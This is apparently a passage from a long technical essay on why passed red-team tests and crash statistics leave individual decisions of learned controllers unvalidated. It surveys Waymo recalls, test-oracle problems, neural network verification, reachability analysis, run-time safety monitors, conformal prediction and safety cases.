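In another case, the car detected the hazard but responded badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mph road on 20 April, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This makes the cars less likely to meet a flood but doesn't change how they would respond to one. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

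### What a good average leaves open

According to company figures in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer that cause serious injuries and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. Injuries are common enough to measure in a fleet of this size. The comparison would favor Waymo if the human drivers drove on more dangerous roads or in worse weather than its cars did.

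Deaths are too rare to support the same confidence. Waymo had reportedly driven 170 million miles by the time of Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, above the US rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. The miles also came from many versions of the software.

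Crash averages are an even poorer measure of how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. According to Waymo's recall report, the bus passings it covers caused no collisions, so they do not affect the crash rate. Yet when an Austin television station asked about the latest violation, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, as Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

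If the fleet illegally passed 1.5 buses a week, the average the Austin district reported, and one passing in 1,000 injured a child, the fleet would injure one child about every 13 years. At two million miles a week, it would drive about 1.3 billion miles in that time. Human drivers would injure about 1,000 people over the same distance, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. One more injury would make no visible difference to Waymo's average injury rate, even if the cars handled stopped buses badly.

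Judging how well Waymo's cars handle stopped school buses requires a failure rate per encounter. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, the 19 passings in Austin could represent one in 20 encounters or one in 20,000.

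## Why a passed exercise does not validate each decision

A failure rate per stopped school bus would show how often a car passes one illegally. It would not show whether each steering and braking command on the way was right. A passed red-team exercise leaves the same gap, for five reasons:

1. The runs cover only a small part of the situations the controller can meet.
2. A run can succeed despite a wrong decision and fail despite a sound one.
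3. Testers often have no agreed right answer for a single action.
4. Counting clean decisions overstates the evidence, and any failure rate from the runs is an average.
5. The result can lapse when the controller, the environment or the adversary changes.

### The situations between the tests

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated driving scenes with 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the car's speed, which allow more than 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. A simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes, and at 20 minutes each, running them all would take over 160,000 years. The researchers began with 90 scenes, enough to include every pair of attribute values at least once. Such a set can miss a failure that needs three particular values together, such as rain, a bend and a dashed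 line.

Far fewer tests would do if a good decision in one situation guaranteed a similar decision in every situation close to it. That inference is sound if the controller's output can change only at a known maximum rate L:

|π(s) − π(s′)| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Here π(s) is the controller's action in situation s. If L is 2 degrees of steering per metre, a car 10 centimetres from a tested position will steer within 0.2 degrees of the tested command. Ordinary training doesn't provide such a limit, so two nearly identical pictures can produce very different commands.

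Small differences can also grow during a run. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares simulated runs whose starting states were only 0.0001 apart. Under some learned controllers, the runs moved apart exponentially. If the distance after t seconds is 0.0001 × e^(λt), it reaches 1 after about 9.2/λ seconds, or 9.2 seconds when λ is 1. Both runs may still succeed, since a robot can walk well with its feet in different places. But the controller faces different situations in each run, so its commands in one are poor evidence about its commands in the other.

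A modest change of situation can make a robot model fail much more often. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model completed 96.75% of standard tasks but only 60.77% when the robot started in a different state. The gap varies between models. *E0.5* (2026) reports that its model completed 83.74% of tasks with changed starting states and 88.78% of all 10,030 altered tasks in the same set of tests, which leaves 1,125 failures.

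### Good outcomes from bad decisions, and the reverse

If only collisions count as failures, a car can pass a test run despite making a bad decision. Suppose a car's network mistakes a shadow for a kerb and steers towards the next lane for a tenth of a second, then corrects the mistake when the next picture is clearer. Another car runs a red light and avoids a collision only because the junction happens to be empty. A third accelerates towards a stopped van, and a separate emergency brake stops it in time. A fourth car drives slowly past parked vans and brakes the moment a child steps out three metres ahead, but still hits the child. That run fails, although the decision to brake was right.

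Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of verdict disagree. They tested three steering networks (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) on the same 90 scenes in two ways. First they showed each network a series of pictures, compared its steering with the angle the simulator had calculated from the road, and accepted an average error below 2.5 degrees. Then they let the network drive and accepted the run if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane.

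| Network | Small error, good run | Small error, bad run | Large error, good run | Large error, bad run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The verdicts disagreed in 46% to 63% of scenes. In nearly all of these, the steering looked accurate but the car still strayed. In one scene, the steering error was below one degree on every picture, but the small errors added up and took the car more than 1.5 metres from the centre.

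In the same figures, 44 of the 46 good runs came with a small average error, and the researchers attribute the other two to roads too short for the car to drift far. A good run was therefore decent evidence against a large average error, but weaker evidence about any one decision, because an error of 25 degrees on one picture in 1,000 adds only 0.025 degrees to the average.

### No agreed answer for a single action

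A test oracle is the rule or program that decides whether a test's result is correct. For a calculator, it can be a table of right answers. For a learned controller, the failure criterion is an oracle for the whole run, but testers usually have no oracle for individual actions, which is one form of the test-oracle problem. In an example from *Gimitest* (2026), a spaceship starts high up with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out. Many different sequences of engine firings would pass.

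In driving, too, more than one decision can be acceptable. A car behind a cyclist might slow down, keep its distance or overtake with plenty of room, but a recording of a human driver contains only one of those choices. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) notes that it is usually hard to determine whether a control decision is "correct". It describes one attempt to do so, which calculates the nearest safe position ahead of the car and accepts a decision that takes the car close to it. The reliability of this check depends on how well the tester defines a safe position.

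Testers can partly avoid the problem by comparing runs. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes looking for cases where a controller solves a task but fails an easier version of it. A car that drives between two parked vans but hits one when the gap is wider has a fault, even if nobody can name the ideal steering angle.

A second approach is to train a challenger and compare it with the controller. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained one using recordings of the controller's test runs, then started both from the same state. If the challenger earned more reward, the controller could have done better. This happened in an average of 2,518 cases per environment across five simulated environments, though the count includes any difference, however small. The challenger, like PAIRED's antagonist, may share the controller's weaknesses,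 so its failure to win doesn't prove that the controller is near its best, although the paper argues that it does. The comparison also uses total reward, so it doesn't identify the action that lost the reward.

#### Comparing a run with an altered copy

Metamorphic testing checks whether a known change to the input has the expected effect on the result. In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 successful simulated runs by five robot models and made five altered versions of each. A synonym in the instruction, an extra object 10 centimetres from the target or a change in brightness should leave the robot's path nearly the same. Telling the robot not to do the task, or moving the target, should change the path.

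With a tolerance of 20 centimetres, this comparison flagged 1,991 runs in which the robot still completed its task. Experts also examined a sample of failures. The researchers found that checks of the final result often passed runs with minor collisions, unstable grips or needlessly long movements.

The researchers set the 20-centimetre tolerance at about the median difference between paths in a preliminary analysis, so the comparison could be expected to flag about half of the altered runs. It flagged 48% of the 9,320 runs, but this is not a failure rate. A mismatch shows only that two paths are inconsistent, not which path is worse or which action caused the difference.

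### Three million decisions in 500 runs

Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and completes 500 ten-minute runs without a failure. Each run contains 6,000 decisions, for a total of three million. The 3/n formula appears to give a 95% upper limit of one bad decision in a million.

That limit assumes the decisions are independent, but each one affects what the controller senses next, and all the decisions in a run share the same road and weather. Suppose the controller gets every decision wrong in a kind of fog that occurs in 0.5% of runs. Then 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, which is 5,000 times the limit, but it still has an 8% chance of completing 500 runs without encountering that fog.

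The failure rate should be calculated per run, and if the runs are independent and resemble real use, its upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. Unless decisions within a run are also independent, the data can't support a stricter limit for decisions. Even the 0.6% limit covers only decisions that would make a run fail, since the test would not record a red light that the car ran safely.

Runs may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence, where x is the probability that a run fails and λ is the probability that a run fails if the previous one did. The runs are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every later run repeats the first result, so 500 clean runs provide no more evidence than one.

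Salako and Zhao then calculate the least confidence that an assessor can justify after a clean test. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the software has no faults at all, φ the probability that failures tend to cluster, and b the failure rate to rule out. As the number of clean runs grows, this minimum confidence approaches

θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ)

With θ at 70%, φ at 10% and b at one in 10,000, the minimum confidence never exceeds 87.5%, however long the test runs. For a system that can't be expected to be free of faults, such as a self-driving car, the minimum confidence can eventually fall as clean runs accumulate, because a very long clean record makes it more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the oracle was missing failures. A few isolated failures can therefore support more confidence than none, because they show that the results don't all simply repeat the first.

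Evidence from before the test can tighten the limit. In an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a cautious Bayesian calculation requires 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under Kalra and Paddock's method, but the result is still an average per mile.

#### An average is not a verdict

The failures behind a 0.6% failure rate could be spread evenly across runs or concentrated in a few, as could GPT-Red's successes against GPT-5.6. Neither the rate nor its upper limit shows whether the controller was right to brake four minutes into run 212.

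Statisticians have studied a similar problem for methods that predict a range of likely answers. Suppose a method gives a range of steering angles that contains the driver's angle for 90% of pictures. If a tenth of the pictures were taken at dusk, the method could be wrong for all of those and right for all the daylight ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed its accuracy for every input would have to return a useless range. These results concern predictions, not controllers, but they show why more data alone doesn't let us judge a single case from an average.

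### When a result lapses

A success rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks. If its stated sensitivity is 99.9999%, it should miss at most one person in a million in the expected operating environment, but it may miss many more in a different one.

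Other drivers are part of a car's environment. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues ran the same planner through the same simulated crossing 15,000 times with each of two groups of drivers (*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, 2020). The planner collided 23 times when the other drivers behaved similarly to one another and 235 times when their behaviour varied more. It followed hand-written rules, but a learned controller would face the same change in traffic.

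The machine around the controller can also change. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) reports that nine robot models succeeded in 93% to 98% of standard runs. The researchers then kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware setup, including its camera position and signal timing. Across the eight models with complete results, success fell to 77% with medium changes and 51% with the largest. Remounting a camera may therefore invalidate an earlier pass, even if the trained network is unchanged.

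Retraining can also invalidate an old result, and so can a new adversary, as the repaired Go programs showed. Salako and Zhao describe earlier methods that let an assessor reuse old evidence when there are grounds to believe the new situation is no worse than the old one, but the assessor needs evidence for that belief too.

### What a stronger search would add

One reply is that a red team searches adaptively for the worst cases, so its failure to find one should count for more than a failure by random sampling. Shi and colleagues' results support this, since their walking robot survived 1,000 trials with random pushes but fell every time to a trained adversary. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a search that used a statistical model of driving software to choose which internal values to corrupt, and 82% of the faults it chose led to hazards.

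How much an empty search proves depends on its power, d, which is the probability that it finds a weakness if there is one. If q is the probability of a weakness before the search, the probability afterwards is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a weakness to 9% when its power, d, is 90%, but only to 41% when d is 30%. Testers rarely know d, and in the road contests different programs found very different numbers of failures in the same controller. Testers could estimate d by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the search finds, but natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

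This reply largely answers the first objection, about coverage, when testers have good evidence that the search is powerful. A perfect search would show that no admissible change makes a run fail, but not that every decision was right, because it looks only for runs that fail the criterion.

### Judging the whole system

Another reply is that validating every decision is the wrong demand, because people in a car care whether it crashes, not whether each steering angle was ideal. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that average prediction error is a poor guide to how a driving network performs on the road, because nobody can predict how small errors will lead to a failure. It therefore tests the network as part of the whole car. Ul Haq and colleagues also prefer this kind of test.

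Judging the whole system rather than each output mostly works for deciding whether to put a car on the road. A network that continually makes and corrects one-degree steering errors can be safe, and a rule that every output must be exact would reject it. But this approach requires good evidence that the whole system is safe in the conditions of use, and no practical amount of testing can provide that evidence for very rare accidents.

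Judging an exercise only by its outcome also makes the result depend on the safeguards that keep errors from causing collisions. Suppose a network accelerates dangerously 100 times in 500 runs, and an emergency brake misses one such event in 1,000. The exercise has a 90% chance of ending without a collision, and in the long run 0.02% of runs end in one. If the maker then fits a cheaper brake that misses one event in 20, the collision rate rises to 1%, although the network is the same. Testers who had recorded each use of the brake would have known about the 100 bad decisions.

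### Replaying a run with one action altered

Testers can also save the state of a simulation, return to it, change an action and see whether the outcome changes. Nishiyama and colleagues did this by going back to two seconds before each collision and trying a different driver. Of the 235 collisions at the crossing, the same planner with different settings could have avoided 102, and a separate cautious controller could have avoided another 53. The researchers classed the remaining 80 as unavoidable, although a better driver or an earlier starting point might have prevented some of them.

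In one avoidable crash during testing, the car braked for a stopped vehicle, then accelerated and hit it. The planner covered only a limited angle ahead, so it had stopped responding to the vehicle. The replay revealed the bad decision behind this crash and the setting that caused it.

Two seconds may not be far enough back. *CounterPlay* (2026), which uses replays to train driving controllers, chooses the starting point with a critic, a network that estimates how well the run is likely to turn out. Let V_max be its highest estimate in a period before the failure and V_f its estimate at the failure. The method restarts from the latest saved state whose estimate is at least

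V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1 and ρ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.7. The choice is only as good as the critic, which is itself a trained network.

A replay that changes one decision is easiest to trust when everything else would have behaved the same way. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its test to short scenes where other road users' behaviour is predetermined, so that researchers can run the alternative and check the prediction. If the driver behind would have reacted to earlier braking, the replay also depends on a model of that driver.

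#### Ranking the decisions

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, extended the idea from failures to all of a controller's decisions. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a simple default action, such as repeating the previous one.
2. Run the controller many times, and in each run replace its action with the default in a random selection of situations.
3. Record whether each run passes.
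4. Rank the situations by how strongly success depends on using the controller's own action there.

If runs pass 90% of the time when the controller chooses the action in a certain bend and 40% of the time when the default action replaces it, that decision matters. If the figures on a straight road are 88% and 87%, the decision there hardly matters. Changing several actions in the same run also helps to reveal cases where either of two actions would have been enough to pass.

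To check the ranking, the researchers kept only the controller's highest-ranked decisions and used the default everywhere else. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, this combination kept 90% of the original performance while using the controller in 22% of steps. Most of the controller's decisions there could have been replaced without much harm, so successful runs were little evidence about them. But in nine of 23 Atari games, the method needed the controller in more than 90% of steps, and in six it never reached 90% of the original performance.

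Testers could apply a simple version of this to the 500 clean runs. Changing each of the three million decisions once and continuing to the end of the run would take nearly 29 years of simulated driving, or about ten days with 1,000 simulators running in real time. Testers would then know which decisions mattered compared with one alternative, but not whether a harmless decision was right, whether a third action would have been better, or what the controller would do in situations outside the 500 runs.

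Checking only the important decisions can also miss what makes a controller bad. In early work on the pole-balancing task, Pouget and colleagues compared a good controller with a poor one. The two chose the same action 80% of the time in the most important tenth of situations, and most of the difference between them was in less important situations.

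## Methods that check single decisions

Replaying a run with one action changed compares two decisions in one situation. Mathematical methods can check every decision in a defined set at once, such as all the commands a network could give while a vehicle is between two positions in a lane. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about the sensors, the machine or its surroundings, which a red team can test.

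### Proving limits on a network's output

Network verification tries to prove that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region. Suppose a tiny network receives d, a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and returns a steering angle in degrees to the left. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, d)

h₂ = max(0, d − 0.5)

steering = 8h₁ − 6h₂

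An engineer wants to prove that for every d from 0 to 1, the network steers 0 to 10 degrees left.

Interval bounds carry the range of d through the network one layer at a time. h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. The steering angle is therefore at most 8 × 1 − 6 × 0 = 8 degrees and at least 8 × 0 − 6 × 0.5 = −3 degrees. This proves the 10-degree limit but not the other requirement, because the lower bound of −3 allows for steering 3 degrees to the right.

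The network never steers at −3 degrees. That bound combines the value of h₁ for a centred car with the value of h₂ for a car one metre out. Splitting the region in half reduces this error. The angle is then between 0 and 4 degrees for d from 0 to 0.5, and between 1 and 8 degrees for d from 0.5 to 1. Neither range includes a negative angle, so the proof covers every position in the region.

A linear bound, which keeps d in the calculation, also proves the requirement and needs no split. In this region h₁ equals d and h₂ is at most 0.5d, so the steering angle is at least 8d − 3d = 5d, which is never negative.

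One counterexample is enough to show that the network does not meet a requirement. If the engineer asked for at least 1 degree of left steering, d = 0.1 would be a counterexample, because the network steers only 0.8 degrees there.

### From ACAS Xu to today's networks

The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network receives five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks, including that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

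Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, on networks with from about 100 adjustable parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 problems, chosen to include hard ones, on image classifiers trained to resist small changes.

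#### How large a region the proof covers

DAVE-2's 250,000 parameters are well within the range of sizes in the competition, but a proof about it would be useful only if it covered a large enough region of inputs. One set of competition problems concerns a classifier that recognises indoor objects from a camera. Its regions cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a proof for such small movements is no evidence about how the classifier behaves when the camera is knocked a centimetre out of place.

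It is hard to describe every possible picture of a taxiway as a range of pixel values, so for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, researchers put a picture-generating network in front of the controller. The combined network takes four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 problems of checking whether the controller's output stayed close to that of a simpler model. The proofs cover only the environment changes that the generator can draw, so they don't cover wet tarmac if the generator never draws it.

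Verification also needs someone to state which outputs are acceptable. That is feasible for an intruder straight ahead, but harder for most driving decisions.

#### Mistakes in the proofs

Verification tools have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave wrong answers or answers without a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

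Running the network on a claimed counterexample easily shows whether it is false, but a false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", a description that would also fit many red-team tests that find no failure.

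Rounding creates another gap. Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds them. An output proved to be just within a limit may therefore exceed it when the network runs.

### Bounding everything the closed loop can do

A proof about a network's output doesn't show where the vehicle will go. Reachability analysis adds a model of the vehicle and its surroundings. It starts with every state the vehicle might be in at the outset, then calculates a set that must contain every state it could be in one step later, and repeats. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so tools calculate a larger one that is sure to contain it:

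X_{t+1} ⊇ g(X_t)

where X_t is the set at step t and g is the combined effect of the controller and the physics. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, no run covered by the model can reach one.

The lane-keeping car with 0.4-metre gusts shows how such a proof can cover a run of any length. If the car is within 0.8 metres of the centre, the controller halves its distance to at most 0.4 metres, and a gust can then push it back out to at most 0.8. A car that starts within 0.8 metres therefore never goes further out. Engineers call this range of positions an invariant set. The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind for simple machines with two to six state variables. The best tools settled all 12, proving six claims and refuting six. But someone first has to find a suitable set, and the proof for the car holds only if no gust pushes it more than 0.4 metres.

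#### Why the bounds grow

Without an invariant set, the tool has to calculate bounds for every step of the run, and small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a machine's two state variables start anywhere in a square, and each step rotates the square by 45 degrees without enlarging it. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to draw a larger box around the rotated square, with sides 1.41 times as long. After ten steps, the sides are 32 times as long as they should be, and the tool may be unable to prove that the machine is safe even if it is.

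Tools can store more complicated shapes, but this takes more computation. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact sets depends on the size of the network, the size of the starting set and the number of steps. In continuous time, the tool must also bound the motion between one command and the next. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that alternates between bounding the network's command and bounding the motion while that command stays constant.

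#### Recent limits

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for these tools that runs alongside the ARCH-COMP falsification contest. Each of its 12 tasks has at most 12 state variables and lasts between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The controllers are small, typically with two or three layers of up to 256 units, and receive quantities such as position and speed instead of camera images.

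One of the four tools, CORA, proved that a drone with 12 state variables reaches and holds its target height in a five-second run. The longest run it verified lasted 20 seconds. It could neither verify nor refute the 40-second spacecraft docking task, because its bounds grew too large even though the simulated runs looked stable. It verified a cart that balances a pole only with the starting range of each of the four variables cut to 40% of its original size, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

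The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single states.

Results also depend on how the physics is modeled. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools on the previous year's tasks, modified so that time advances in fixed steps. None could settle the drone or docking tasks. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved six of the eight requirements that appeared to be true.

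#### The pilot's response

One of the contest tasks concerns VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. An intruder is about 130 feet below a descending aircraft, and their heights must differ by more than 100 feet at each of the next ten seconds. Whether they meet this requirement depends on how hard the pilot accelerates after each piece of advice.

| Initial descent | Pilot uses middle allowed acceleration | Pilot uses worst allowed acceleration |
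|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved safe | Violation |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violation | Violation |
| 28.5 feet per second | Violation | Violation |

In the second row, the same networks are safe with one assumed pilot and unsafe with another. The violations in the last two rows are weak evidence against the networks. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and the pilot immediately applies the strongest upward acceleration the model allows, one-third of gravity. After two seconds, the aircraft is only 99.5 feet above the intruder. No advice could have met the requirement from that starting position, so a proved violation, like a red-team failure, needs to be checked for whether the requirement could have been met at all.

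### Handing control to a trusted controller

A proof made before use has to cover every situation in the region. A run-time monitor has an easier task, because it only has to check the action that the learned controller has just proposed. It works with a simple backup controller that engineers can analyse fully, such as one that brakes to a stop. The switching rule is:

1. Estimate the machine's current state, with an allowance for error.
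2. Work out everywhere the proposed action could take the machine from any state within that allowance.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from all of those places, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, give control to the backup.

If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, every later state has the same property, because each allowed action preserves it and so does the backup. This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it still holds after retraining. The rule shows only that the machine could still recover from an allowed action, not that the action was a good one.

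#### A stopping-distance check

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, expresses the check for one action as

worst violation = the largest c_k(a, s), over every rule k and every state s in U

Here a is the proposed action, and U is the set of states consistent with the sensor evidence. Each c_k is a safety rule whose value is zero or less when the action complies. The monitor allows the action only if the worst-case value is zero or less.

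Or gives the example of a warehouse robot whose stopping distance is

d_stop = vτ + v²/(2b) + margin

where v is its speed, τ its reaction delay and b its braking. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, the monitor must not let the robot continue at that speed.

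A safety filter replaces a forbidden command with the closest permitted one, which here is a speed of about 1.04 metres per second, so the robot doesn't necessarily have to stop. Another common method, the control barrier function, limits how fast the robot may approach danger. For example, the rule might be that the distance to a wall may shrink by at most half its current value per second. The robot could then approach at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, but only at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away.

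#### What the guarantee rests on

Suppose the robot has 1 metre of free space. The monitor allows 1.2 metres per second because the calculated stopping distance, including the margin, is 0.95 metres. But if a wet floor makes the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but its model of the brakes was wrong.

The sensors can cause the same problem. If an old map shows an open aisle where someone has since left a pallet, the monitor will detect plenty of free space. Or calls this a silent failure, because every component keeps running normally while the robot acts on wrong information about its surroundings. The review finds that safety filters and backup controllers generally assume a valid estimate of the machine's state. A red team testing such a robot should therefore try wet floors, glass doors and moved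 pallets, as well as scenes that confuse the network.

A monitor that shares the controller's sensors may fail when the controller does. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) describe how to build a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. They suggest that the monitor use information such as the weather and the time of day rather than the camera images or the network's own output. The monitor learns from simulated runs to predict when the aircraft will stray too far, so that a person or another trusted system can take over.

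The warning has to come early enough for the takeover to work, but it should not be triggered by every brief disturbance. TaxiNet may recover from a small patch of skid marks but not from a long one, so the monitor uses a period of recent data. Because the monitor learns from examples, it can miss a failure unlike those in its simulations, and it doesn't provide the guarantee of a proven switching rule.

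### Adapting a controller outside its design conditions

A developer may also want a guarantee to hold outside the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) tested one approach, SAVE, on a simulated ship that has to avoid other vessels.

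SAVE divides those conditions into situations, such as "many small vessels nearby and little time before a collision". It uses test data to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to each of the others or to a failure, and updates these probabilities during operation. If the calculated risk becomes too high, it requires the ship to make an emergency stop in the most dangerous situation, then recalculates the risk. It repeats this for up to four situations.

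In 20 variants with disturbed probabilities, the unadapted controller always broke at least one requirement. SAVE found a controller that met every requirement in 14 of those variants. But the requirements were very loose. One only required the probability of a near collision within the ship's next 50 situations to be below 95%. A constant risk of about 5.8% per situation would reach that limit, so the formal guarantee doesn't establish that a controller is safe enough for a real ship.

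The guarantee also depends on the model ruling out failure after an emergency stop, although at sea another vessel could still hit the stopped ship. The researchers created the unfamiliar conditions by changing the model's probabilities at random, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly SAVE would recognise a real change or how accurately it would estimate the new risks.

### Error ranges that hold on average

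A monitor needs to know how wrong its sensors might be. Conformal prediction can turn past errors into a range for the next estimate, without any analysis of the network that produces it:

1. Collect n cases that the network did not train on, and record the size of its error in each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and let q be the kth smallest error.
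4. For a new case, report the network's estimate plus or minus q.

The guarantee is

P(the true value is within q of the estimate) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the n old ones, in the sense that every order of the n + 1 cases was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 old cases and an α of 10%, k is 90, so the new error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error.

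This probability is an average over all the cases that might arise, so a robot's distance ranges could be right 90% of the time overall and still be mostly wrong in rain.

Engineers can calculate separate ranges for dry and rainy weather, and the guarantee then holds on average within each group. But the ranges may still fail more often in rain at night than in rain by day. Barber and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, no amount of subdivision gives an exact guarantee for every individual case.

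#### From one estimate to a whole run

A 90% range is also too weak for a fast controller. At 30 estimates a second, about three would fall outside their range every second. One remedy is to treat a whole run as a single case and record only its largest error. With 19 past runs and an α of 5%, k is 19, so q is the largest error in all of them. There is then at least a 95% chance that every error in the next run is no larger than q. For a miss rate of one in a million, the same method needs 999,999 past runs, which is another form of the limit on testing very safe systems.

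A red team deliberately breaks the assumption behind the guarantee by choosing unusual cases. If 40% of its runs go outside a range meant to hold in 95% of ordinary runs, the calculation was not necessarily wrong, but the result shows which conditions the ordinary runs missed or included too rarely. Retraining the controller can also break the assumption if the new version takes the robot to different places.

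Conformal prediction can also be used in place of a full proof. Ladner and colleagues describe two verification tools that do this for networks too large for the tools' exact methods. The results are then probabilities, so some input in the region could still produce a bad output.

### What safety cases ask of testing

No single method covers the sensors, the network, the machine and the surroundings together. Developers therefore combine evidence from several methods in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

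UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a safety standard for autonomous products that is built around a safety case. The developer has to identify the hazards, explain why the evidence is sufficient, and have the case independently assessed. The standard doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a pass mark for a red-team exercise.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a more process-based approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Its "learning assurance" covers collecting data and training and verifying a network. Developers must define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, keep the test data separate, and check that small or adverse changes in the input don't cause unacceptable outputs. They must also verify the network again in the form that will run on the aircraft, which addresses the gap that rounding leaves in many proofs. The guidance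 covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones.

For the warehouse robot, part of a safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Main evidence | Changes a red team could try |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes at 1.6 m/s² or better | Brake tests | Wet floors, heavy loads, worn tyres |
| Clearance errors stay within the allowance | Conformal ranges from ordinary runs | Glass, low objects, moved pallets |
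| The monitor blocks every action that breaks the stopping rule | Proof of the rule, software tests | Delayed or conflicting sensor data |
| The robot operates only where these claims hold | Site rules and operating records | Open doors, altered layouts |

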